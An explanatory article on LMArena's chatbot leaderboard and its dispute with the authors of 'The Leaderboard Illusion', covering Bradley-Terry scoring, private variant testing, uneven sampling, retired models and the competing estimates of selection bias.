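# LMArena's response to "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the leaderboard policies that followed

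## How the leaderboard works and what the critics alleged

LMArena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by users' votes. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and other universities opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, and since early 2026 it has been called Arena. Its leaderboard is the most cited crowdsourced ranking of chatbots, and AI companies quote their place on it when they launch a product. In April 2025, the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused LMArena of practices that favoured a few large companies. LMArena disputed several of the paper's facts, defended private testing of unreleased models, and promised changes.

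### From votes to scores

Leaderboard scores are based on battles, in which a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the user votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of the system, explains that the site asks for comparisons instead of marks because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. The site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and more than 3 million votes by the time of the critics' paper.

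Ranking by plain win rate would not do, since a model that met only weak opponents would come out on top. LMArena began with Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, and in December 2023 moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength, written β. The probability that competitor i beats competitor j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

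$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. LMArena then converts each strength into an Arena score, R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β, which looks like a chess rating. On that scale the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Suppose one model scores 1300 and another 1200. The exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and the stronger model's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Gaps near the top are far smaller. In a sample table released with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking code, second place was 37 points above tenth, which gives the stronger model about a 55% chance of winning. A practice that raises a score by a couple of dozen points can therefore move a model up several places.

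LMArena also computes a margin of error for each score, which gives an interval around it. In the founders' scheme, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Because some pairs of models are compared much more often than others, Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so that a pair shown ten times as often would not count ten times as much.

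Singh and colleagues based their case on three conditions that the votes must meet. First, sampling must be unbiased, so the results that enter the ranking should fairly represent what a model can do and not be selected because they were favorable. Second, test conditions must stay constant. The method places A above C because A beats B and B beats C, which works only if the comparisons are made under the same conditions. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, we still can't tell whether Tom would beat Ronald at tennis. Third, the network of comparisons must be connected. If the models fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, or if one group wins every battle against the other, the calculation has no unique finite answer.

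The founders had addressed a related concern. Chiang and colleagues pointed out that, with suitable error formulas, the margins of error stay valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry equation only roughly describes real win rates. This does not correct for votes that somebody has selected.

### The Llama 4 entry

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In its launch statement, preserved in the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Llama 4*, Meta said an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

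The downloadable version of Maverick was a different model from the leaderboard entry, and users soon noticed that it lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, which were full of long, heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said that it was updating its policies and adding the downloadable version to the site as well.

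Meta had a partial excuse. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", and no rule specifically forbade customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted at the time. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

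In early April, the public did not know how many versions Meta had tested on LMArena's users before choosing that one, but a group of researchers had been counting them.

### The audit

"The Leaderboard Illusion" has thirteen authors. Eight worked at Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others came from Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo, MIT, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The authors disclosed that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The study grew out of Cohere's submission of an open-weight model, Aya Expanse, in October 2024, when the authors noticed that it appeared in few battles. They wrote to LMArena to ask why, and in the discussions that followed they learned that some providers were testing several private variants of a model at once. In December LMArena published a policy that promised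 consistent sampling. The authors kept seeing code-named models and uneven sampling, and set out to measure both.

Their data cover about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, with leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025. The 2 million battles are no use for counting private variants, though, because LMArena strips private battles from the logs it releases. For those, and for sampling rates, Singh and colleagues wrote a script that visited the site between January and March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script asked the models who they were and who had trained them. It followed up with something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie so as not to disturb the ranking. (LMArena in any case discards votes where a model gives itself away.)

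A chatbot's statement about who made it is weak evidence, and "The Leaderboard Illusion" acknowledges that some of its attributions might be wrong. LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, mostly identified themselves as ChatGPT. The paper attributes them to LMArena based on knowledge of the project behind the code names. It could not identify 14 private models. Of the 27 variants it credits to Meta, seven carry the code name "unicorn-engine" and were attributed from a total of 18 replies, all of which identified the model as Llama. But Llama's weights are public, so a model that calls itself Llama may come from another company that built on it. Two of Nvidia's private variants called themselves Llama, though they also named Nvidia. The evidence for some other Meta variants is stronger, with "kronus" naming Meta 73 times and "polus" 57 times. The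 paper lists every code name and invites corrections. Its count for Meta could be off by several in either direction, but is very unlikely to be off by 20.

### Private variants

By this method, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, Google had 10, Amazon had 7 and academic laboratories had none. A smaller scrape of the leaderboard for image questions found 16 more from Meta. Singh and colleagues sometimes place all 27 in March alone. That cannot be right, because their own sampling records show two of them in battles in February. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they don't name Meta, writing instead that one provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

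Private testing matters to the ranking because votes are noisy, so the same model tested twice will get slightly different scores. A provider that tests many variants privately and publishes only the highest score is selecting partly for luck. "The Leaderboard Illusion" proves that whenever scores vary, the expected value of the highest is strictly greater than the expected value of any single score. This selection bias violates the condition of unbiased sampling, and reweighting the published votes cannot correct it because the lower scores are never published.

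The critics' strongest allegation is that only some providers knew they could test several variants at once, and it does not depend on the exact number of variants. LMArena tells users that the site includes code-named models and that companies test many variations to find the best. It defends the practice as letting the public influence which models go forward. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found no variants from academic groups and concluded that LMArena had told only some providers about the option. That is plausible, although a university group with a single finished model would have had little to submit even if it had known.

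### Sampling rates

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports the highest daily rate for any model from each provider, counting only days with at least 100 collected battles. The rate was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

These percentages come from small numbers. Google's is 52 of 152 battles on January 31, for a private variant called "enigma". OpenAI's is 34 of 100 on February 28, for GPT-4.5, one day after the date in that model's version name. Reka's is 5 of 151. The measure is also biased upward because it takes the highest of many noisy daily rates, and Google had eighteen models to Reka's one. But chance alone does not explain a rate of 34%, since a model with a true rate of 10% would exceed 20% in a sample of 150 battles on fewer than one day in a thousand.

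A more serious alternative explanation is that LMArena gave extra battles to new models and to those in the top ten, as Singh and colleagues themselves report. Providers that launch often would then show high peaks even if LMArena favoured no provider by name. But Reka's entry, also a private variant and so presumably just as new, got a tenth of what "enigma" got.

Uneven sampling is not a fault in itself. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a deliberately uneven rule, under which the chance of showing a pair is proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its margin of error:

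$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n+1}}$$

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and σ² is the variance of its estimated win rate. If the variances were equal, a pair with 100 votes would get about a thousand times the weight of a pair with 10,000. The critics saw no evidence that LMArena was using this rule, and the pattern they measured does not resemble what the rule would produce.

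It is less clear how much the imbalance distorts scores, as opposed to giving some providers more data. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave several rating systems part of two vote collections, one of them from Chatbot Arena, and checked the resulting rankings against the votes they had held back. Bradley-Terry did well only when the models had even numbers of comparisons. LMArena addresses the imbalance by reweighting, which, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities LMArena sets. A model with few battles still has a wide margin of error. LMArena listed reweighting among its recent upgrades when it released its code, some time after the critics' paper, so the April 2025 scores may not have used it.

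### Retired models

LMArena's public code listed 47 models as deprecated, meaning retired from battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025. They called these models silently deprecated, meaning that they were still on the leaderboard but had a sampling rate near zero, and that their providers had not been notified.

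The two counts overlap, since together they exceed 243. The paper's own percentages suggest that 205 is the number of all inactive models, including those on the official list. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that 86.6% of the 83 open-weight models and 87.8% of the 41 fully open-source models were silently deprecated, or about 108 models. It also reports that open models make up 64% of all silently deprecated models, which implies a total of roughly 170, still more than three times the number on the official list. The difference between kinds of model is smaller than the headline suggests. Counting both official and silent deprecation, 80% of proprietary models had been retired, compared with 87.8% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models.

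Retiring old models is unavoidable, and Bradley-Terry can normally handle this because the old results still link the models that remain. The critics object that users' prompts change over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian prompts alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

To show what could follow, Singh and colleagues simulated battles among four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. D does poorly on the first kind, where it beats B only 10% of the time. It does well on the second, where it beats B 80% of the time and C 90%. Only A usually beats D on the second kind, winning 80% of their battles. The simulation runs for 1,000 battles drawn mostly from the first kind of task, then 1,000 drawn mostly from the second. All four models stay to the end in one run, while D is removed halfway through in the other.

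Retiring D reorders the whole table, even though none of the models has changed. D drops because its record now consists mainly of the task it is bad at. A also drops because it can no longer beat D, which has become a strong opponent. B and C rise because they avoid battles they would have lost. A companion simulation with seven models tested the need for a connected network, and it also produced the wrong order once most pairs could no longer meet. "The Leaderboard Illusion" did not show, however, that LMArena's real network had broken up.

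The four-model example proves that the effect is possible, but its win rates change much more than one would expect of real chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on real chatbots, using 1.26 million LMArena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters became harsher, and in 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. When voters did pick a winner, however, they chose the stronger model as often in August 2024 as in January. This is evidence against a large-scale change in the models' order during those months. But the result is an average over many pairs, and some pairs could have switched order without changing it, so a few retired models may still be like model D.

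## LMArena's defence of pre-release testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared on April 29, 2025, and by the next day LMArena had replied twice on X. It made its full case in an undated blog post, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. LMArena probably published the post in May or early June, because in it LMArena promises to mark retired models clearly, and in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* it announces a public list of them as of June 15, 2025.

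LMArena thanked the critics and accepted some of their recommendations, but it defended private testing. It argued that the rules had been public for over a year and applied to every provider, and that users benefit when companies release the version people like best.

### The 2024 policy

Singh and colleagues had described the private testing of many variants as an "unstated policy". LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on March 1, 2024. The policy is a blog post by LMSYS, the academic group that then ran Chatbot Arena with a Berkeley laboratory. The May 31, 2024 version lists four steps for testing an unreleased model (LMSYS, 2024). The team adds the model to battles under an anonymous label and keeps it there until the rating settles or the provider withdraws it. The team then gives the provider the rating privately, along with up to 20% of the votes, and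 removes the model.

LMArena may have added the section on unreleased models slightly later than it claims. The section was public by April 30, 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Mysterious 'gpt2-chatbot' AI Model Appears Suddenly, Confuses Experts* wrote that LMSYS had only just added it, when a chatbot of unknown origin appeared on the site. One comment is weak evidence, and the two-month difference matters little because either date is about a year before "The Leaderboard Illusion". LMSYS was also open about the practice at the time. Gizmodo quoted its statement that it had "partnered with several model developers" on preview tests and would not list the models until they went public.

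LMArena is therefore right that it had publicly disclosed anonymous testing, private results and withdrawal. But the policy did not state that providers could test many variants at once. It refers to "unreleased models" in the plural, which leaves room for several, but its four steps follow a single model. They do not mention running versions side by side and choosing between them, and they set no limit on the number of versions. A company reading the policy in 2024 could reasonably have taken it for a way to preview a finished model. LMArena more or less conceded this when it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. It added that statement in mid-2025.

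In its 2024 policy, LMSYS also promised to release a share of the data on models that never reached the leaderboard, with their names replaced by "anonymous". This would have given outsiders some idea of how much private testing was going on, though not of who was doing it. But the logs that LMArena released left out private battles.

### Who knew to ask

LMArena answered the charge of favouritism by saying that any provider can submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as the site has capacity. In a post on X, quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, LMArena wrote that it had "always tried to honor all the evaluation requests we have received". It argued that if one provider chooses to submit more tests than another, that is not unfair to the other.

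This answer doesn't address the complaint, which was that small providers didn't know what they could ask for, not that LMArena turned them away. The critics' main evidence is Cohere's experience. Cohere had been submitting models since March 2024 but, according to Singh and colleagues, learned about testing several variants only in its talks with LMArena that November. Cohere has a stake in the dispute, but the only earlier announcement that LMArena cites in reply is the 2024 policy, which does not mention the option.

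LMArena offered Cohere as a counterexample. It said it had helped Cohere test nine pre-release models since January 2025, counting vision models (which answer questions about images), and that this was two to three times as many as "labs like xAI/OpenAI". "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports four private variants from Cohere between January and March. It says Cohere submitted all four for the study, to measure what a provider gains from private testing, and had never submitted any before.

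The two counts cover different periods, and LMArena did not list the nine models it counted. Cohere also launched two models in March 2025, Aya Vision and Command A, and tests of those might explain part of the gap. Even if nine is the right number, all nine tests came after Cohere had found out about the practice, so they are good evidence that LMArena agreed when a mid-sized company asked, but no evidence that such companies knew they could ask.

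LMArena's comparison also weakens another of its arguments, that larger labs "naturally submit more models because they develop more models". If nine is two to three times the figure for OpenAI and xAI, those companies ran only three to five tests each. The critics counted 27 for Meta on the main leaderboard alone. OpenAI is also a large developer, so size cannot fully explain the gap. Companies evidently differed in how much they chose to use private testing, as LMArena said on X. Such differences are fair if every company knew it had the choice.

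Capacity is also limited, because each battle takes a volunteer's time and compares only two models. In Cohere's experiment, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A provider with many variants therefore gets more data as well as more chances at a high score, and some of those battles could have gone to other providers' models. LMArena did not explain how it divides capacity when requests exceed it. In 2024, LMSYS had called its decisions about which models to add "rather ad-hoc" and based on what the community seemed to want, and LMArena kept that wording in its mid-2025 policy. Such a rule will tend to favour famous companies, even if nobody intends it to. LMArena (2025), in a post that counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations, similarly attributed the strong presence of Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI to their being very active in releasing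 models that users are eager to try.

### Publishing only the released model's score

In its first reply on X, LMArena said its policy was designed to stop providers from reporting their highest test score: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly."

The rule is meant to prevent a company from releasing one version of a model and advertising the score of another. It had failed to prevent something very similar with Llama 4 a few weeks earlier. In the statement Willison preserved, LMArena attributed this to Meta's interpretation of the policy.

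The rule does not prevent what the critics describe, even when everyone follows it. If a company tests ten variants that score between 1260 and 1300 and releases the one that scored 1300, LMArena publishes the released model's score, as promised, but that score is also the highest of the ten. New votes may later lower it. But LMArena acknowledged that it had until then listed such models once they had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing", so the score on launch day could rest on the same votes that had led the company to pick that variant.

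Within a day of the paper's release, Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that he was disappointed by LMArena's reply because it did not address the point he found most interesting. If companies can submit dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest, he argued, the site is encouraging them to game it. LMArena's second post, which complained of factual errors, did not address this either. Willison asked for a footnote on any model in first place, linking to the number of variants its provider had tested and the scores of those it didn't ship. Readers could then see whether a company had built a family of models that all scored well or had mainly been tuning for the voters.

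In its later blog post, LMArena addressed part of the objection by arguing that the gain from picking a lucky score is very small. This claim depends on the disputed numbers. LMArena did not offer the footnote, and wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

The two sides are closer on private testing itself than their language suggests. Singh and colleagues accept that it has valid uses, since it lets users try models in development while the provider stays anonymous. They want a public limit on the number of variants, and they want every score published. They stood by their main charge after LMArena's response, and the NeurIPS conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues still listed "Private testing & handpicking scores" as the first finding.

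### What a benchmark is for

LMArena's best argument is that testing helps select the models people prefer. It made this argument in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on one of the simulations in "The Leaderboard Illusion". One variant can score higher than another because it was lucky in its votes or because people like it more. Luck matters less as votes accumulate, and a score gap that reflects a real preference is not an error. LMArena wrote that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" The Decoder reports that LMArena made the same case on X, calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

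LMArena's defence of pre-release testing is right for someone choosing a chatbot. If a company tests ten versions and releases the one people truly prefer, that version's high score is accurate and users get a better product.

This defence is less convincing when people use the leaderboard to compare companies. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average than the other. The provider of the weaker family tests several variants and releases the best, while the other provider submits a single model without knowing how its alternatives would have done. The weaker family's model ranks higher, and that ranking can be correct, because the released model may be better than its rival. But it misleads readers who conclude that the weaker family's provider is better at building models, because the other provider may have had a stronger version that it never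 tested.

What voters like also differs from what makes a model good. Developers normally choose between versions of a model on one set of questions and report its performance on another, so that the choice does not inflate the result. LMArena can reply that it gets new questions and voters every day. This corrects for lucky scores, but new voters are likely to share the tastes of the old ones. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better on the site. A company that picks its variant for such features will keep the advantage however many votes come in. That advantage can be large. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version of Llama 4 Maverick did much worse on LMArena than the customised one.

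Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla who had no part in the study, had noticed a mismatch of this kind. The Decoder quotes him as saying he grew "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of all others but did worse in his own use. Claude 3.5, one of the best models he had used, ranked much lower. He also saw small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. These are one expert's impressions, and they do not show that private testing caused the mismatch, because voters whose tastes differed from his would produce the same pattern.

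Karpathy thought LMArena could improve, but also suggested looking at the rankings of OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models. Its rankings reflect which models its customers use, and those customers have good reason to choose well. Willison, who relayed the suggestion, pointed out that a single large customer could distort such a ranking by changing models.

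Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere Labs, who co-wrote the paper, argued for a stricter standard: "The Arena is powerful, and its outsized influence demands scientific integrity." In its response, LMArena described its mission in similar terms, as "truthful and scientific evaluation", which is a more demanding aim than helping companies choose which models to release.

### Showing the best models more often

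LMArena defended its uneven sampling on similar grounds. It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve its users' experience, and the biggest labs often have several of the best. This is reasonable up to a point, because voters are unpaid and fewer would come back if most battles were between weak or outdated models.

LMArena's explanation does not cover everything the critics measured. Google's peak sampling rate of 34% was for a private variant, which had no public score and so could not rank among the leaders. LMArena might have expected the variant to be good, or wanted votes on it quickly, but it gave neither reason. It also wrote that its policy explains sampling "in detail", but the 2024 text has no rule on how often a model appears. The policy of December 2024 did address this, and Singh and colleagues found that actual rates were often inconsistent with it.

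The policy may also help leading companies stay ahead, a side effect that LMArena does not mention in its reply. Their models appear more often, so they receive the most prompts, which they may be able to use in training.

### Interests on both sides

Cohere had something to gain from a less trusted leaderboard. Hemmadi (2025), in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, reported that Cohere's newest model, Command A, ranked 19th when *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out. Nick Frosst, one of Cohere's founders, had already said that the test doesn't measure whether a model suits businesses, Cohere's target customers. During the study, Cohere also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena they were identical, so volunteers voted in an experiment they didn't know about. Singh and colleagues say they used only two copies to limit the number of votes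 this used.

In 2024, LMSYS said that LMArena was funded entirely by gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits, with "no strings attached". API credits pay for the use of a company's models, so some of these gifts presumably came from companies on the leaderboard. In April 2025, the month the paper appeared, the volunteer project became a for-profit start-up, according to Hemmadi. Contrary Research names its founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica. LMSYS's 2024 policy answered a question about funding and conflicts of interest, but that question is missing from the mid-2025 version.

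LMArena depends on the providers it ranks, because unreleased models draw users to the site and only providers can supply them. In return, under its April 2026 policy, Arena still shares conversation data from pre-release tests with providers to help them improve their models. If LMArena published the score of every failed variant, some providers would probably bring fewer models, or none. LMArena therefore has a commercial reason to keep those scores private, whatever it believes about the purpose of a benchmark.

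## The disputed numbers

LMArena claims that a provider gains very little by picking its luckiest variant. It calculated a gain of about 11 Arena points from fifty variants. Singh and colleagues had estimated about 100 points from ten, nearly three times the gap between second and tenth place in LMArena's sample table. The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

### 100 points or 11

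The critics' figure came from a simple simulation. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they drew that many scores from a bell curve centred on 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 runs. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the simulation left out the Bradley-Terry model and that the result therefore depended entirely on the width of the bell curve, which the critics had chosen arbitrarily.

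LMArena is right about this. The best of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. With a standard deviation of 30, the same simulation would have produced a gain of 46 points.

LMArena's own simulation started from real votes. It entered the same model many times over, scored each copy with the Bradley-Terry model, and checked how far luck had lifted the best one. With 50 copies and 3,000 votes, LMArena put the effect at around 11 points. Its technical note also gives a general rule:

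$$\text{expected luck} = C\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{n}}$$

Here M is the number of variants, n is the number of battles behind each score, and C is a constant. The rule combines two standard results. A score's standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of battles, and in evenly matched battles it is 347.4/√n on the Arena scale, according to Singh and colleagues. The highest score among M equally good variants is roughly √(2 ln M) standard errors above their true score. Multiplying the two gives the rule, with C at about 491. Quadrupling the number of battles halves the boost from luck, and going from 10 variants to 50 raises it by less than half.

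In an appendix to a May 2025 revision of the paper, Singh and colleagues calculate that luck alone produces a gain of 17.7 points among 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. For 20 variants that differ, they report a gain of 50 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. The 100-point figure would require a standard deviation more than twice as large.

The correction is incomplete, because the summary at the start of the paper's section on private testing still gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's note attributes the 100 points to 20 variants instead. In the response on Arena's current site, LMArena still disputes the 100-point claim without mentioning the lower figure.

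### Luck and real strength

A calculation that neither side published shows how the figures fit together. Suppose each variant gets 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, so that its score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants will then score about 14 points too high on average. (The critics' 17.7 is higher because √(2 ln M) is an upper limit, which the true average approaches slowly.)

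If the variants really differ, with a standard deviation of 25 points, noise raises the standard deviation of their measured scores to √(25² + 6.3²), or 25.8 points. The best of 20 scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is 48 points. Real differences account for 94% of the variance, and so for the same share of the gain. About 45 of the 48 points therefore reflect the chosen variant's real strength with LMArena's voters, and the other 3 are luck.

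New votes reduce only the part of the score that came from luck. If the released model collects 9,000 more votes, its lucky first 3,000 make up a quarter of the total, and the error shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

| Variants tested | Gain from luck at 3,000 votes | Gain from real differences | Luck left after 9,000 more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 identical | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 27 identical | 13 | 0 | 3 |
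| 20 with a standard deviation of 25 | 3 | 45 | under 1 |

So LMArena is right that the bias is small and temporary, if "bias" means error in the published score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how luck inflates the top of AI leaderboards, defines bias as the expected difference between the leading model's score and that model's true score. This definition includes the 3 points but not the 45.

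Singh and colleagues instead measure the bias from the average of the provider's variants, so they conclude in their appendix that "Selection bias does not vanish" however many votes come in. The remaining gap is the benefit of choosing among variants, which doesn't make the chosen variant's score wrong.

But even a small error can matter when scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that luck had inflated the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 percentage points. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

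In its note, LMArena also treats 3,000 votes as a minimum, although it had been listing pre-release models after 2,000. At 2,000 votes, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 17 points.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the critics' count of 27 Meta variants to calculate how large a lead must be to be statistically convincing after hidden testing. Because the variants are related, 27 of them raise the required lead only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. This reduction arises on fixed tests, where sibling models tend to miss the same questions. It is probably small on LMArena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters.

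Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead lacked statistical support even assuming no private testing. It is a mistake to read meaning into a one-place lead on such a leaderboard, whether or not companies pick their best variants.

The 45 points of real strength could reflect a better model or a closer fit to one audience. Neither simulation can distinguish between these explanations, because both measure strength by voters' preferences.

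### Cohere's live tests

Singh and colleagues also tested multiple submissions on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere vision model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena complained that "The Leaderboard Illusion" left out the margins of error, which LMArena had shared with the critics. LMArena gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20, while the paper gave the lower score as 1052. With margins that wide, two identical copies of a model would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise, as LMArena said.

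But the critics wanted to show that noise lets a provider gain points by submitting the same model twice, not that one copy was better. The test illustrates this, though a single pair can't measure the average gain. LMArena also wrote that there was "no evidence that rankings would differ". Four models scored between the two copies, but LMArena's ranks account for margins of error, so the copies could still have shared a rank.

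The margins also suggest that these scores were based on far fewer than 3,000 votes. If they are the usual 95% margins, 27 points corresponds to about 600 votes in evenly matched battles, and 20 points to about 1,200. A provider that tested ten identical variants with 600 votes each and picked the highest-scoring one would gain about 22 points by luck. If it then kept only that variant in battles until it had 2,000 votes in total, about 7 of those points would remain.

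The second test compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists by Cohere's internal measures, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If their margins of error were similar to those of the smaller model, equally good models would differ by that much only about one time in forty, so some of the gap is probably real.

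These scores call for caution. Singh and colleagues describe them as the "extreme ends" of what the two versions obtained, which suggests that they are not typical, and one pair is weak evidence of how much a company's variants usually differ. The pair fits a standard deviation of 25 points well and one of 65 less well. In their NeurIPS slides, Singh and colleagues still present the experiment as showing that providers can "skew Arena scores upwards". The identical copies support this only for gains due to luck, and the 32B pair mostly shows the benefit of choosing between different models.

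### The share of open models

Another dispute, over how much of LMArena's data goes to open models, is mostly about how models are labeled. LMArena objected to the claim that open-source models represent 8.8% of the leaderboard. In its own statistics of April 27, 2025, open models accounted for 40.9%.

Both figures are roughly right. The 8.8% covers 41 models with licences that Singh and colleagues class as fully open-source, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. It excludes models with more restrictive licences, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which they class as open-weight. In the revised paper, the 83 open-weight models account for 29.7%. The two groups total 38.5%, less than three points below LMArena's figure. Different dates or labels could explain the remaining gap, since Singh and colleagues counted a model as proprietary if LMArena listed its licence as "Other" or only as a dash.

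The 8.8% was therefore a poor measure of how open models as a whole fared. The correction weakens the critics' wider argument about unequal data but does not overturn it. By their count, 119 proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, so the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one.

The data is also concentrated among a few companies. OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. Together they received about as much as all 124 open models, although Google's share presumably includes its own open models. Singh and colleagues kept these percentages in their NeurIPS abstract but replaced the companies' names with "the top two providers".

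Developers also do not receive data from every battle involving their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt LMArena sends it. A developer whose open model runs on someone else's servers often has to rely on public data or ask LMArena for 20% of the battles involving its model. LMArena's 40.9% figure therefore probably overstates how much data the developers of open models received.

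### What the data is worth

Unequal access matters most if providers can use the data to climb the leaderboard. To test whether they can, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from LMArena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. The training was otherwise the same.

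Each version then answered the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed test of difficult user questions published by LMArena. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The version without LMArena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. The last figure is 112% higher than the first, which is the increase cited in the paper's abstract.

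LMArena objected that the experiment had not taken place on its leaderboard. ArenaHard uses the same 500 prompts every time and an AI judge instead of human voters. "The Leaderboard Illusion" had reported gains of up to 112% "on the arena distribution", which a reader could easily take to mean LMArena itself. The NeurIPS abstract describes the gains as "on ArenaHard, a test set from the arena distribution", which is accurate and answers LMArena's objection to the wording.

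It is less clear whether the result would hold with human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's ranking correlates 98.6% with LMArena's, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on very similar prompts. Taken at face value, the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be worth about 200 Arena points, but they did not show a gain of any size with human voters.

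AI judges also make errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a test in which an AI model judged pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena's users had already voted on. The raw verdicts gave biased win rates, and with some judges they could distort the ranking of the models. The paper proposes collecting human votes on a small part of the data, a tenth in this test, and using them to correct the rest. Singh and colleagues report no such correction.

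The experiment also had no version trained on ordinary chat conversations from another source, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from LMArena's data in particular or would have come from any large set of real users' questions.

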